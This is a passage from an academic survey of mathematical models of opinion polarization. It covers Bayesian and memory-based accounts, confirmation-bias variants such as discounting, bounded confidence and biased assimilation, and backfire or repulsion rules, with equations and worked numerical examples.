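The main objection to this defence of divergence, made by Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) in *Rational social and political polarization*, is that the prior beliefs it needs may themselves be irrational, since Bayes' rule only governs how beliefs change. Few philosophers hold that every prior is as good as any other. A listener who updates flawlessly but thinks, for no reason, that all doctors say the opposite of the truth is still unreasonable. Singer and colleagues add that appealing to different priors does not explain why whole groups of people come to share the same ones.

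### Limited memory

Singer and colleagues therefore looked for polarization among agents who start without such suspicions. In their simulations, groups of 50 agents exchange reasons for or against a single proposition, such as that a defendant is guilty. There are 500 possible reasons, each with a fixed strength that all agents agree on. Each agent adds up the strengths of the reasons it remembers on each side and believes the side with the greater total. At each step, a randomly chosen agent shares one of its reasons with everyone.

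Agents who never forget anything always converge in the end, because they all collect the same reasons. The interesting cases are agents who can remember only seven. On receiving an eighth reason, they have to drop one, and Singer and colleagues compared three ways of choosing it:

- Agents who forget a reason at random come to share the same seven, after about 3,600 steps on average.
- Agents who forget the weakest reason, whichever side it supports, do so after about 800 steps.
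- Agents who first work out which side all eight reasons favour, and then forget the weakest reason on the other side, usually split into two lasting camps. Only 36 of 1,000 such groups came to share the same reasons.

When agents also received reasons directly from the world, none of 1,000 groups using the last method converged, and the camps were further apart, even though every agent hears every reason that anyone shares. The agents also weigh a new reason fairly before they decide what to drop, and an unwelcome one can change their minds.

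It is less clear whether that way of forgetting is rational. Singer and colleagues argue that if the evidence as a whole favours one side, an agent should regard the reasons for the other side as misleading, and so as the best ones to forget. They also object to always forgetting the weakest reason, because an agent may receive a modest reason that changes which side its evidence favours, forget it at once, and return to a view it has just seen to be wrong.

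But a reviewer of the paper noticed that their favoured method also has odd results. For example, an agent might remember reasons of strength 10, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for a proposition and reasons of strength 7 and 6 against it. The balance is 14 to 13, so the agent barely believes the proposition. It then hears one more reason in favour, of strength 0.5. Under this method, it must keep the new reason and forget the opposing reason of strength 6. The balance becomes 14.5 to 7, so the agent now firmly believes the proposition on almost no new evidence.

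Singer and colleagues reply that coherence is only one consideration among several, and they tested gentler methods of forgetting. In one, reasons for the agent's own side count double when it decides what to forget. About half the groups still polarized without outside reasons, and 84% did with them. Polarization is therefore a robust result of favouring one's own side in memory, but this does not show that doing so is rational. An agent that knows it tends to forget opposing reasons could lower its confidence to allow for the loss. It could also keep a running total of the reasons' strengths instead of the reasons themselves, but it would then not recognise a reason it had heard before and would count it twice.

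### Polarization that people can see coming

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) objects to Bayesian explanations such as Jern and colleagues' on other grounds, arguing that they cannot account for polarization that people predict in themselves. In standard Bayesian models, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how probable each is. Philosophers call this condition Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property. The listener who distrusts the source satisfies this condition. Before the source speaks, an assertion and a denial are equally likely, and they would move the listener's belief to 0.26 and 0.74 respectively, which average to the present 0.5. The listener can therefore expect their belief to change but cannot predict in which direction.

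Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. Dorst gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Most Oxford students accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most Harvard students rejected. Cohen had no opinion on it, and choosing Oxford was no evidence for it, but the choice made it predictable that he would come to accept it. The same holds for someone who moves to a very liberal city or a very conservative town. A standard Bayesian can't predict the direction of their own shift in this way, whatever their priors or their trust in others. Dorst extends the point to models in which simulated inquirers distrust one another.

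Dorst rejects the standard model rather than concluding, as most people would, that predictable polarization is irrational. Dorst argues that the model leaves no room for ambiguous evidence, which a rational person may be unsure how to interpret. In a word puzzle, for example, someone sees a few letters with gaps between them and has to judge whether any word fits. Finding a word settles the question, but failing to find one is harder to interpret, because there may be no word or the person may have missed it.

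Suppose that half of all such puzzles have a solution, and that a solver finds half of the solutions that exist. A quarter of searches succeed, and the solver's belief that the puzzle has a solution rises from 0.5 to 1. In the other three quarters, Bayes' rule would lower it to 1/3, keeping the average belief at 0.5. If the solver is unsure what the failure means and lowers the belief only to 0.45, the average rises to about 0.59. Over many puzzles, the solver becomes confident that more than half have solutions, and could have predicted this at the start.

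The same asymmetry can separate two people who disagree. Those who believe a claim tend to be better at finding flaws in the arguments against it. When they find a flaw, they can discount the argument, and when they don't, they remain unsure whether it has one. Their opponents tend to be better at finding flaws in the arguments for the claim, so the same set of arguments moves the two sides apart. *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti, 2016) describes a similar process among agents who have already shared all their arguments. Each agent looks hardest for replies to the unwelcome arguments, and agents who began on different sides can end up on different sides again.

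The obvious objection is that Reflection seems right, as Dorst admits. If I expect that a better-informed and rational version of me will believe something, I seem to have a reason to believe it now. A solver who knows how often searches fail is therefore not justified in stopping at 0.45. Dorst answers that each search still makes the solver more accurate on average. In the example, the average squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.18, so searching is better than not searching. But full correction would reduce the error to 0.17, and anyone who can foresee the drift in their own opinions has at least some of the information needed to correct for it.

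## Confirmation bias and its different formal versions

Confirmation bias means discounting views far from one's own more than the evidence warrants. Some discounting can be reasonable, because a view's distance from one's own can be a reason to doubt its source. Modellers have formalized the bias in at least four ways: agents give distant views less weight, ignore them altogether, accept the part of mixed evidence that suits them, or choose whom to listen to. On a strongly connected graph, agents who merely give distant views less weight almost always reach consensus, but agents who favour the part of mixed evidence that suits them can start as moderates and end at opposite extremes.

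### Giving distant views less weight

Alvim, Knight and Valencia first studied confirmation bias on influence graphs through simulations, in *Toward a Formal Model for Group Polarization in Social Networks* (2019). Two years later, Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, proved what the simulations had suggested. Their discounting rule multiplies each pull on an agent by one minus the gap:

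$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j I_{ji}\,\bigl(1-|x_j(t)-x_i(t)|\bigr)\,\bigl(x_j(t)-x_i(t)\bigr).$$

Here $I_{ji}$ is the influence of agent $j$ on agent $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of agents who influence $i$, including $i$ itself. Without the middle factor, this is the classical update.

Suppose two agents start at 0.1 and 0.9 and influence each other with strength 0.5. Each has two influencers, itself and the other, so an averaging agent moves a quarter of the gap toward the other. Since both move, the gap halves at every step. With discounting, a gap of $d$ shrinks by only $0.5\,d\,(1-d)$ per step.

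| Step | Gap with averaging | Gap with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The pull is proportional to $d(1-d)$, which is largest at a gap of $d = 0.5$ and falls symmetrically on either side. An agent therefore moves as far in response to a gap of 0.8 as to one of 0.2. Agents who start far apart converge slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Two agents who start 0.999 apart are still 0.94 apart after ten steps, and anyone who stopped the simulation there would probably report permanent polarization. Over the next eleven steps, the gap shrinks to 0.07.

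Alvim and colleagues proved that a strongly connected group under this rule always converges to a single belief, unless every agent starts at exactly 0 or 1. The proof resembles the one for averaging, which relies on a smallest positive weight. Discounting changes the weights at each step, but they still have a positive minimum because beliefs never leave their initial range, so the largest gap between them never grows. If that gap starts at 0.8, discounting never multiplies a pull by less than 0.2.

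However, the proof guarantees much slower convergence. In a group of ten with a largest gap of 0.8, the guaranteed reduction per round of nine steps is $5^9$ (nearly two million) times smaller than for averaging. Actual convergence is usually far faster than either guarantee.

The exception arises because agents at 0 and 1 are a full unit apart, which makes the factor zero. If everyone holds one of these two beliefs, nobody moves. But a single agent in between is enough to lead to consensus. That agent draws the agents it influences away from the ends, those agents do the same to the ones they influence, and nobody who has left an end returns to it. After at most $n-1$ steps everyone is strictly between 0 and 1, and the main argument applies.

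Discounting can also change the belief a group converges to. If influence is mutual and equal along every tie, and everyone has the same number of influencers, the group converges to the average of its starting beliefs with or without discounting. This can fail when influence is one-way. Suppose A hears only C, B hears only A, and C hears only B, each with influence 0.5, and A, B and C start at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. All three converge to 0.5 under plain averaging but to about 0.44 with discounting. A faces the largest initial gap, 0.8, so it rises slowly while B and C come down.

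Like the weakened influence that Abelson studied, this version of confirmation bias therefore delays consensus without preventing it.

### Which responses guarantee consensus

The factor of one minus the gap is somewhat arbitrary, and real people presumably differ in how they react. *A Multi-Agent Model for Opinion Evolution under Cognitive Biases* (Alvim, Gaspar da Silva and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets each agent have a different response function for each of its influencers. The function takes the signed gap between their opinions and returns a movement. The agent's opinion shifts by the average of these movements, weighted by each influencer's share of the total influence on the agent, but stops at 0 or 1.

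The possible responses fall into four regions. The table shows how each kind of agent responds to an influencer whose belief is 0.4 higher than its own.

| Region | Movement before weighting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malleable | Up by 0.4 or more | Averaging: up by 0.4 |
| Receptive but resistant | Up by more than 0 and less than 0.4 | Discounting: up by 0.24 |
| Insular | None | An agent that ignores the influencer |
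| Backfire | Down | An agent that the influencer repels |

If the graph is strongly connected and every response function is continuous and lies in the receptive but resistant region, the group reaches consensus from any starting point. The functions can otherwise have any shape, so agents will still agree even if one discounts distant views slightly and another almost completely.

Averaging counts as malleable because agents in this version of the model need not give any weight to their own views. Two averaging agents can therefore swap beliefs forever, as in the earlier example. An agent whose response is always smaller than the gap between their beliefs can't move all the way to the other's position, so resistance to others prevents this swapping, as self-weight did before.

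The original discounting function is just outside the receptive region because its response to a gap of exactly 1 is zero. The 2024 paper adds a tiny constant to the formula, which keeps that response just above zero and removes the exception for groups that start entirely at the extremes.

The proof begins with the agents who hold the highest belief. As long as the group disagrees, at least one of them hears a lower belief and lowers its own, and no agent below the maximum can rise to it. After a finite number of steps, no agent holds the old maximum, so the highest belief has fallen. Continuity ensures that these falls don't become so small that the highest belief never meets the lowest. If the group kept approaching some state of disagreement, the highest belief would have to stay constant from that state onward, but it eventually falls from any such state.

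An example from the same paper shows that agents can fail to agree without continuity. Two agents start at 0 and 1. When the gap between them is 0.5 or less, each moves half the gap toward the other. When the gap is larger, each moves only one eighth of the excess over 0.5. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.875, then 0.781, and approaches 0.5 without reaching it, so the agents end near 0.25 and 0.75. If they had started 0.5 apart, they would have agreed after one step.

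Leaving the receptive region can also prevent consensus. Insular agents with different beliefs keep them, and agents who move away from each other can end at opposite extremes. Malleable agents can overshoot. In one simulation, two agents start 0.001 apart, each moves further than the gap between them, and they finish at opposite ends of the scale. *Consensus in Models for Opinion Dynamics with Generalized-Bias* (2024) proves a similar consensus result for a wider class of continuous biases.

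### Ignoring distant views

Bounded confidence models assume that agents ignore every view more than a fixed distance from their own, called the confidence bound $\varepsilon$. Two versions appeared in 2000. In the version by Deffuant, Weisbuch and others, two random agents meet at each step. If their beliefs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, both move to the midpoint, and otherwise neither moves. *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) explored the other version through simulations. In that version, all agents update at the same time, and each moves to the unweighted average of all beliefs within $\varepsilon$ of its own, with its own included.

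This second rule can split a population. For example, in a group of eight agents with a bound of 0.25, three start at 0.2, one at 0.4, one at 0.6 and three at 0.8. At first a chain of acceptable views connects them all, since the agents at 0.2 listen to the one at 0.4, who listens to the one at 0.6, who listens to those at 0.8.

After one step, the three agents at 0.2 have moved to 0.25. The agent at 0.4 hears three agents at 0.2 and only one at 0.6, so it drops to 0.32. By symmetry, the agent at 0.6 rises to 0.68. These two were the only link between the sides, and they are now 0.36 apart, which exceeds the bound. At the next step the lower four agents settle at 0.2675 and the upper four at 0.7325, and no agent moves again. With a bound of 0.45, the same eight agents would all reach 0.5 in two steps.

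Whether the split counts as an increase in polarization depends on the measure. With the same parameters as before and no bins, the Esteban-Ray score rises from 49 to 77, but the variance falls from 0.070 to 0.054 because the outer agents have moved inward. Bounded confidence can sort a spread of opinions into two distinct camps, but each agent still averages, so no camp can lie outside the range of the starting beliefs.

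Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, describes the long-run behavior of both versions when all agents have the same bound $\varepsilon$. Opinions settle in both versions, and in the Hegselmann-Krause version they do so in a finite number of steps. Any two agents then either agree exactly or differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so a bound of 0.25 allows at most four clusters on a scale from 0 to 1. In the pairwise version, a very large population spread evenly over the scale reaches consensus whenever the bound is at least 0.5. Smaller bounds can leave several clusters, and whether these count as polarization depends on their number and size.

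Starnini and colleagues report that the Hegselmann-Krause model changes irregularly from fragmentation to consensus as the confidence bound grows, so a slightly larger bound sometimes turns consensus back into disagreement. In a mixed population, open-minded and closed-minded agents can reach consensus together even when both groups' bounds are too small for consensus in a uniform population. The average opinion of a mixed population can also drift toward an extreme, which never happens in the pairwise version if everyone has the same bound.

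Consensus fails here because agents can remain far enough apart that they have no influence on each other. If views beyond the bound received a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, and everyone could hear everyone, the weights would again have a positive minimum and the group would eventually agree. This might take a very long time, since two agents who give each other a weight of 0.001 need about 350 steps to halve their gap. Discounting and bounded confidence can therefore look much the same over a short period, and it would be hard to tell a weight of 0.001 from zero in an experiment, even though the model's long-run prediction depends on the difference.

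### Favouring congenial evidence

Biased assimilation concerns evidence rather than people. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, based their rule on the 1979 death penalty experiment. In the model, a neighbour at 0.7 supplies 0.7 units of support for the statement and 0.3 units against it. An agent at $x$ multiplies the support in favour by $x^b$ and the support against by $(1-x)^b$, where $b$ is the strength of the bias. If $s$ is the weighted sum of the neighbours' beliefs, $d$ the sum of their weights and $w$ the agent's weight on its own belief, then

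$$x(t+1)=\frac{w\,x+x^b s}{w+x^b s+(1-x)^b(d-s)},$$

with all quantities on the right taken at step $t$. At $b=0$ this is the averaging rule.

When $b=1$, Dandekar and colleagues compare the process to drawing balls from urns. Each agent has an urn of red and blue balls, and the share of red balls is its belief. The agent looks at one random ball from a neighbour's urn and one from its own. If the colours match, it adds another ball of that colour to its own urn and throws out a ball at random. If they don't match, it changes nothing. An agent with mostly red balls therefore accepts most of the red balls it sees and few of the blue ones.

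This rule can take agents outside their initial range. With $b=1$ and no self-weight, an agent at 0.8 whose neighbours are all at 0.6 moves to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.6}{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4}\approx0.86.$$

An averaging agent would have moved down. This agent's neighbours lean in favour of the statement, and the agent takes their support as a reason to lean further in favour. Under a backfire rule, it would react against its neighbours instead.

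The effect on a single agent depends on whether $b$ is above or below 1. Suppose an agent's sources hold fixed opinions that average 0.6. With $b=2$, the agent ends at 1 if it starts above 0.4 and at 0 if it starts below. With $b=0.5$, it ends at about 0.69 from any starting point between 0 and 1. The same information can therefore make a strongly biased agent certain of either side, while a mildly biased agent is still open to persuasion.

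**Two islands.** Dandekar and colleagues then put these agents on a network of two equally large groups, or islands. People have more ties within their own island than across, and the ratio between the two is the degree of homophily, $h$. All agents have the same bias and no self-weight. Everyone on one island starts at the same belief above 0.5, and everyone on the other starts equally far below it. The outcome depends on $b$:

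- Below $2/(h+1)$, both islands converge to 0.5.
- Between $2/(h+1)$ and 1, they settle at two different beliefs, equally far from 0.5.
- At 1 or above, one island goes to 1 and the other to 0.

The lower threshold comes from what happens near the midpoint, where each step multiplies the distance between the islands by about

$$b+\frac{h-1}{h+1}.$$

The fraction is the part of the distance that would remain after averaging alone, and the bias adds $b$ to it. The distance shrinks only if the sum is below 1, which gives the threshold. If people have three times as many ties within their island as across, the threshold is 0.5. Starting from 0.6 and 0.4, such a network ends as follows:

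| Bias $b$ | First island | Second island |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Dandekar and colleagues call the middle outcome persistent disagreement. They reserve "polarization" for a process that increases disagreement along ties, and whether this outcome qualifies depends on the starting opinions. A bias of 0.6 more than triples the gap between opinions that start at 0.6 and 0.4, but it reduces the gap between opinions that start at 0.95 and 0.05. In both cases, the result is two large, uniform camps with distant opinions. Dandekar and colleagues also prove that averaging never increases disagreement along ties, however strong the homophily.

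The main objection to the rule is that agents keep moving even when everyone agrees. If everyone starts at 0.6, with $b=1$ and no self-weight, the whole group moves to 0.69, then to 0.84 and 0.96, and eventually to 1. This drift happens for any positive bias, and self-weight slows it but doesn't stop it.

Consensus at 0.5 is unstable on every strongly connected network, while consensus at 0 or 1 is stable, as Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019) proved in *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation*. The two islands converge to 0.5 only because their starting opinions are equally far from it on opposite sides. For example, with three times as many ties within islands as between them and a bias of 0.25, islands that start at 0.7 and 0.3 meet at 0.5. If the second island starts at 0.31 instead, the two still come together, but then they drift to 1 as a group.

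Some movement of this kind is realistic, since mock juries show group polarization, and it can even be rational. With $b=1$, no self-weight and a single neighbour, the formula multiplies the agent's odds by the neighbour's odds. Bayes' rule requires the same update if both started with even odds and the neighbour's belief rests on independent evidence, as in the earlier case of two people at 0.8.

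But the model applies the same multiplication at every step, even though nobody has found anything new. So at $b=1$, much of the apparent confirmation bias could equally be a failure to notice repetition. Telling people where a claim came from might help with repetition but not with bias. There is also some evidence that opinions don't regularly move beyond their initial range. Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics*, cite recent work on small groups and on social media in which final opinions tended to stay within that range.

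Dandekar and colleagues also analysed a variant in which bias in judging people has the opposite effect. As before, the agent compares one ball from each urn. If they match, the agent treats the neighbour as similar, draws a fresh ball from the neighbour's urn and adds it to its own, whatever the colour. The agent still trusts similar neighbours more, but it also takes in their beliefs that conflict with its own. Agents therefore average opinions with changing weights, and disagreement along ties never increases.

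### Choosing whom to hear

People can also avoid exposure to unwelcome views. Bounded confidence has a similar effect, since agents whose beliefs differ by more than the bound don't influence each other. But these agents stay connected, and they influence each other again as soon as their beliefs come close enough. On social media, someone who unfollows an account may never see its posts again, even if its author's views change.

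In the earlier group of eight, the outcome depends on whether agents check their ties once or repeatedly. If each agent drops everyone more than 0.25 away at the start and keeps the remaining ties, the ties through the middle still connect the group, and averaging brings everyone to 0.5. If agents check their ties again at every step, the two in the middle drop each other after the first step, and the group splits into clusters at 0.2675 and 0.7325, the same result as under bounded confidence.

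Unfollowing is probably less mechanical than this. Suppose two people start 0.8 apart, with mutual influence of 0.5 as before, and the single tie between them has a 20% chance of breaking before each step while the gap is above 0.3. If both people average, the gap is above 0.3 for only two steps, and the tie survives with probability $0.8^2$, or 64%. If they discount distant views, the gap stays above 0.3 for five steps, and the probability falls to 33%. Discounting alone would not keep them apart, but it slows their convergence and so leaves more time for the tie to break.

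Cutting ties preserves differences that influence would otherwise have removed, but it doesn't itself change anyone's belief. If the people on each side then average their beliefs only with each other, each side settles within its own starting range. A few ties that people can't easily drop may be enough to prevent the split, as in the simulations by Musco and colleagues.

Agents may also favour similar partners without excluding anyone. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) describes Sîrbu and colleagues' variant of the pairwise bounded confidence model, in which an agent is more likely to meet others with similar opinions. In another variant, agents influence each other only if they are also similar in traits such as age and education. Without a confidence bound, a preference for similar partners should work much like discounting. Meetings between distant agents become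 rare, but they still bring the group together as long as they continue and have some effect. A strict requirement of similar traits can cut groups off from each other permanently, whatever their opinions.

Dandekar and colleagues modelled software that chooses which books to recommend to users, based on what other users own. Each book is red or blue. A biased user whose books are 60% red accepts a red recommendation with probability 0.6 and a blue one with probability 0.4, while an unbiased user accepts both colours with equal probability. The system counts as polarizing if, on average, the share of red among the books a mostly red user accepts is higher than among the books the user already owns.

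Two of the three algorithms begin with a random book from the user's collection or a random path through similar users, so their recommendations stay fairly mixed. These algorithms polarize only biased users. For example, if 55% of recommendations are red, about 65% of the books the biased user accepts are red. The third algorithm recommends the book that comes up most often over many random paths. In a large enough market, this is always a red book for a user who owns mostly red books, so the algorithm polarizes even users with no bias. These results apply to one recommendation at a time, in a market that doesn't change as people buy books.

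### Which versions polarize

The group of eight allows a direct comparison. Three agents again start at 0.2, one at 0.4, one at 0.6 and three at 0.8. Each agent can hear all the others, who have equal influence. The agents under biased assimilation have no self-weight.

| Rule | Final beliefs |
|---|---|
| Averaging | All at 0.5 |
| Discounting by one minus the gap | All at 0.5 |
| Bounded confidence, bound 0.45 | All at 0.5 |
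| Bounded confidence, bound 0.25 | Four at 0.27, four at 0.73 |
| Averaging, with ties over 0.25 dropped at every step | Four at 0.27, four at 0.73 |
| Biased assimilation, $b=1$ | All at 0.5, but only from a symmetric start |
| Biased assimilation, $b=2$ | Four at 0, four at 1 |

With $b=2$, the agents polarize although they have no tendency to associate with their own side. This fits a result by Xia and colleagues that a split between opinions 0 and 1 is stable if every agent has a strong bias, even on a network where everyone hears everyone. If every agent has a weak bias, such a split is unstable on any strongly connected network. In intermediate cases, its stability depends on the structure of the network.

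Discounting doesn't produce polarization because every view still pulls agents toward it. Bounded confidence and broken ties remove the pull between distant agents, which can create opposed camps but can't make anyone more extreme than the most extreme agent at the start. Of the four versions, only biased assimilation turns moderates into extremists, because agents treat even mild support as a reason to go further and can count the same support again at the next step. Evidence that people give less weight to distant views therefore doesn't by itself support a model in which confirmation bias causes polarization. The evidence would also have to show that the weight falls to zero, that people break off contact, or that they become more extreme after hearing mixed or mildly favourable views.

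## The backfire rule and when it splits a population

Under the backfire rule, an agent moves away from a view that is far enough from its own. Discounting only weakens the pull of a distant view, and bounded confidence removes it. Backfire can therefore raise the highest belief in a group and lower the lowest, which averaging and discounting never do. Two moderates can drive each other to opposite ends of the scale, but this usually depends on how far apart they start.

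### From averaging to repulsion in one formula

A single formula can produce averaging, discounting and backfire. Let $x$ be the other agent's belief minus the agent's own, and let the response be

$$x\left(1-\frac{|x|}{c}\right).$$

When $c$ is very large, the fraction hardly matters and the agent averages. At $c=1$ the formula is the discounting rule. When $c$ is below 1, the agent moves toward views less than $c$ away, ignores a view exactly $c$ away, and moves away from any view farther than that.

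Suppose that $c=0.5$ and that two agents, equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides, influence each other with strength 0.5. As in the earlier examples, each agent divides this strength by two, the number of its influencers (itself and the other agent), so it moves by a quarter of its response. Until the agents reach the ends of the scale, a gap of $d$ becomes $0.5d+d^2$ at the next step.

| Step | Gap starting at 0.4 | Gap starting at 0.5 | Gap starting at 0.6 |
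|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The gap of 0.5 is unstable because any small departure from it grows by about half at every step. The starting beliefs therefore determine whether a strongly connected group agrees under the backfire rule, as well as which belief it agrees on, whereas under averaging they determine only the latter.

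If every gap in the group starts below $c$, no agent repels another. The agents only move closer together, so the largest gap never grows, and a strongly connected group reaches consensus just as it does under discounting. In the earlier group of eight, three agents start at 0.2, one at 0.4, one at 0.6 and three at 0.8, so the largest gap is 0.6. If everyone hears everyone equally and $c=0.6$, all eight agree at 0.5. If $c=0.5$, four are at 0 and four at 1 after six steps.

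A mediator can sometimes prevent a split. With $c=0.5$, two agents at 0.22 and 0.78 would separate if left alone, because the distance between them, 0.56, exceeds $c$. If a third agent at 0.5 joins them and all three influence one another equally, the mediator pulls each outer agent 0.12 toward the middle, while the opposite agent pushes it 0.07 away, so the three come together. If the outer agents start at 0.18 and 0.82 instead, the push is stronger than the pull, and they move to the ends. The mediator then stays at 0.5 only if it is exactly halfway between them, and from 0.51 it would drift to 1.

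### Acceptance, indifference and rejection

The psychological idea behind such rules predates the models. In 1961 Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out social judgment theory, which holds that a person's reaction to a message depends on where it falls relative to their own position. Messages in the "latitude of acceptance" draw the person closer (assimilation), while those in the "latitude of rejection" can push them away (contrast). Between the two is a latitude of non-commitment, made up of positions the person neither accepts nor rejects.

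Jager and Amblard (2004) turned this theory into a simulation in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*. Opinions run from −1 to 1, so distances are twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step two random agents meet. If the gap between their opinions is below a threshold $U$, each moves toward the other by a fixed fraction of the gap. If the gap is above a higher threshold $T$, each moves away by the same fraction. If it is between the two thresholds, neither moves. With a fraction of 0.1, $U=0.4$ and $T=0.6$, agents 0.2 apart each move 0.02 toward the other, and agents 0.9 apart each move 0.09 away.

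They ran the model with 400 agents whose opinions started at random points on the scale. Typical runs ended as follows:

| Accept up to $U$ | Reject beyond $T$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | Consensus near the average |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Two camps at the extremes |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Two extreme camps and one in the centre |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | Five groups: the extremes, the centre, and about 0.4 on either side |

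In the third case, the central group survives because extremists on both sides push its members equally, and because once the groups have formed, the extremes are 1.0 away, inside the zone of indifference. In the fourth case, an agent at 0.4 stays where it is because it is 1.4 from the opposite extreme, which is too close for repulsion, and too far from any other group for attraction. An agent at 0.7 is 1.7 from the opposite extreme, which pushes it outward until it joins the nearer extreme.

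In social judgment theory, people who care strongly about an issue have a narrow zone of non-commitment. Jager and Amblard represent these people as agents whose $T$ is only slightly above $U$. They suggest that in a crisis the zone almost disappears, and people either accept or reject whatever they hear. A narrow zone polarizes the population only if the agents also accept only opinions close to their own, so that many of their meetings end in rejection.

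The model simplifies the theory in at least one important way. According to Stefanelli and Seidl's *Moderate and Polarized Opinions* (2014), the theory predicts that opinion change is more probable in the latitude of non-commitment, but Jager and Amblard's agents never move in response to a view in that zone.

The three main outcomes (consensus, two camps and several groups) also appeared when agents were placed on a grid and interacted only with their four neighbours. One grid of 2,500 agents reached consensus, but when Jager and Amblard enlarged it to 10,000 agents, different regions held different opinions, with smooth transitions between them and a few dissenters in the most extreme areas. They attribute this to population size, though it may also be partly due to time, since an opinion takes longer to cross a larger grid.

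### When there is no zone of indifference

Without a zone of indifference, a third camp can't last. *Polarization in Attraction-Repulsion Models* (Cornacchia, Singer and Abbe, 2020) studies agents whose opinions attract each other up to a threshold distance and repel each other beyond it. If any two agents can meet, and each meeting changes the gap between their opinions by at least some fixed proportion, then with probability 1 the group ends either in consensus or with every agent at one of the extremes, 0 or 1.

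The proof shows that from any starting point some finite series of meetings leads close to one of these outcomes. If the threshold is below 0.5 and two agents disagree by more than the threshold, repeated meetings between them drive one nearly to 0 and the other nearly to 1. Every other agent is then at least about 0.5 away from one of the two. This distance exceeds the threshold, so repeated meetings with that agent push the other to the opposite end. If no two agents disagree by more than the threshold, meetings only pull them together, and they come to agree. Because agents meet at random, such a series is always possible and eventually happens.

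The theorem doesn't determine which outcome occurs. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated populations with beliefs spread over the whole scale, in which attracted agents halve the gap between them and repelled agents each move halfway to the end of the scale. In larger populations, the change from polarization to consensus as the threshold rose was almost a step. With ten million agents, a threshold of 0.52 produced two equal camps at the ends, and a threshold of 0.53 produced consensus at 0.5. They conjecture that the transition is sharp.

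Judging a model by its outcome after unlimited time can be misleading. In *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021) gave 100 agents a similar rule, except that only one agent moves at each meeting and agents with similar opinions meet more often. Opinions started in a bell curve around 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25 or less, the population split between the extremes of 0 and 1, and at 0.55 or more, it reached agreement.

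The cases in between were less predictable. At a threshold of 0.25, about 80 agents first gathered near the centre, with about ten at each extreme. Each group of extremists kept pushing moderates toward the opposite extreme until no moderates remained. At 0.35, about 90 agents gathered near the centre. Extremists pushed some of them outward, but less often, and the majority drew them back.

That majority was still there after 2.5 million steps, or about 70 years if each agent gets one chance a day to interact. The argument of Cornacchia and colleagues suggests that some unlikely series of meetings would eventually break it up, but for practical purposes the population had not polarized.

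### Repulsion between opposite sides

The rules so far depend on the distance between two beliefs. Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation*, made repulsion depend on which side of neutral each agent is on, and how firmly. Their model is called BEBA, after the two effects in the title. Opinions again run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. The weight that agent $i$ gives to neighbour $j$ is

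$$w_{ij}=\beta\,y_i\,y_j+1,$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their opinions and $\beta$, the entrenchment parameter, sets the strength of both biases. If the two are on the same side, the product is positive and the weight exceeds 1. If they are on opposite sides, the weight is below 1, and it becomes negative once $\beta$ times the product falls below −1. The agent then takes a weighted average in the usual way:

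$$y_i(t+1)=\frac{w_{ii}\,y_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j}{w_{ii}+\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

where $w_{ii}$ is the fixed weight on its own opinion, set to 1 below.

A negative weight makes an opponent's view count toward the agent's own side in the numerator. It also shrinks the denominator, which makes the result more extreme. The formula can therefore give values below −1 or above 1, which Chen and colleagues clip to the nearest limit. If the denominator is zero or negative, the agent's opinion goes straight to −1 or 1, whichever is on its side.

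Two agents at 0.5 and −0.5 show the threshold. The product of their opinions is −0.25, so each gives the other a weight of $1-\beta/4$, which is zero at $\beta=4$. At $\beta=3$ the weight is 0.25, and the first agent moves to

$$\frac{0.5+0.25\times(-0.5)}{1+0.25}=0.3.$$

At $\beta=5$ the weight is −0.25, and the same calculation gives $0.625/0.75$, or about 0.83. The second agent always mirrors the first.

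| Step | $\beta=3$ | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.50 | ±0.50 | ±0.50 |
| 1 | ±0.30 | ±0.50 | ±0.83 |
| 2 | ±0.05 | ±0.50 | ±1 |

At $\beta=5$ the denominator is already negative in the second step, so the agents reach the ends through the special rule.

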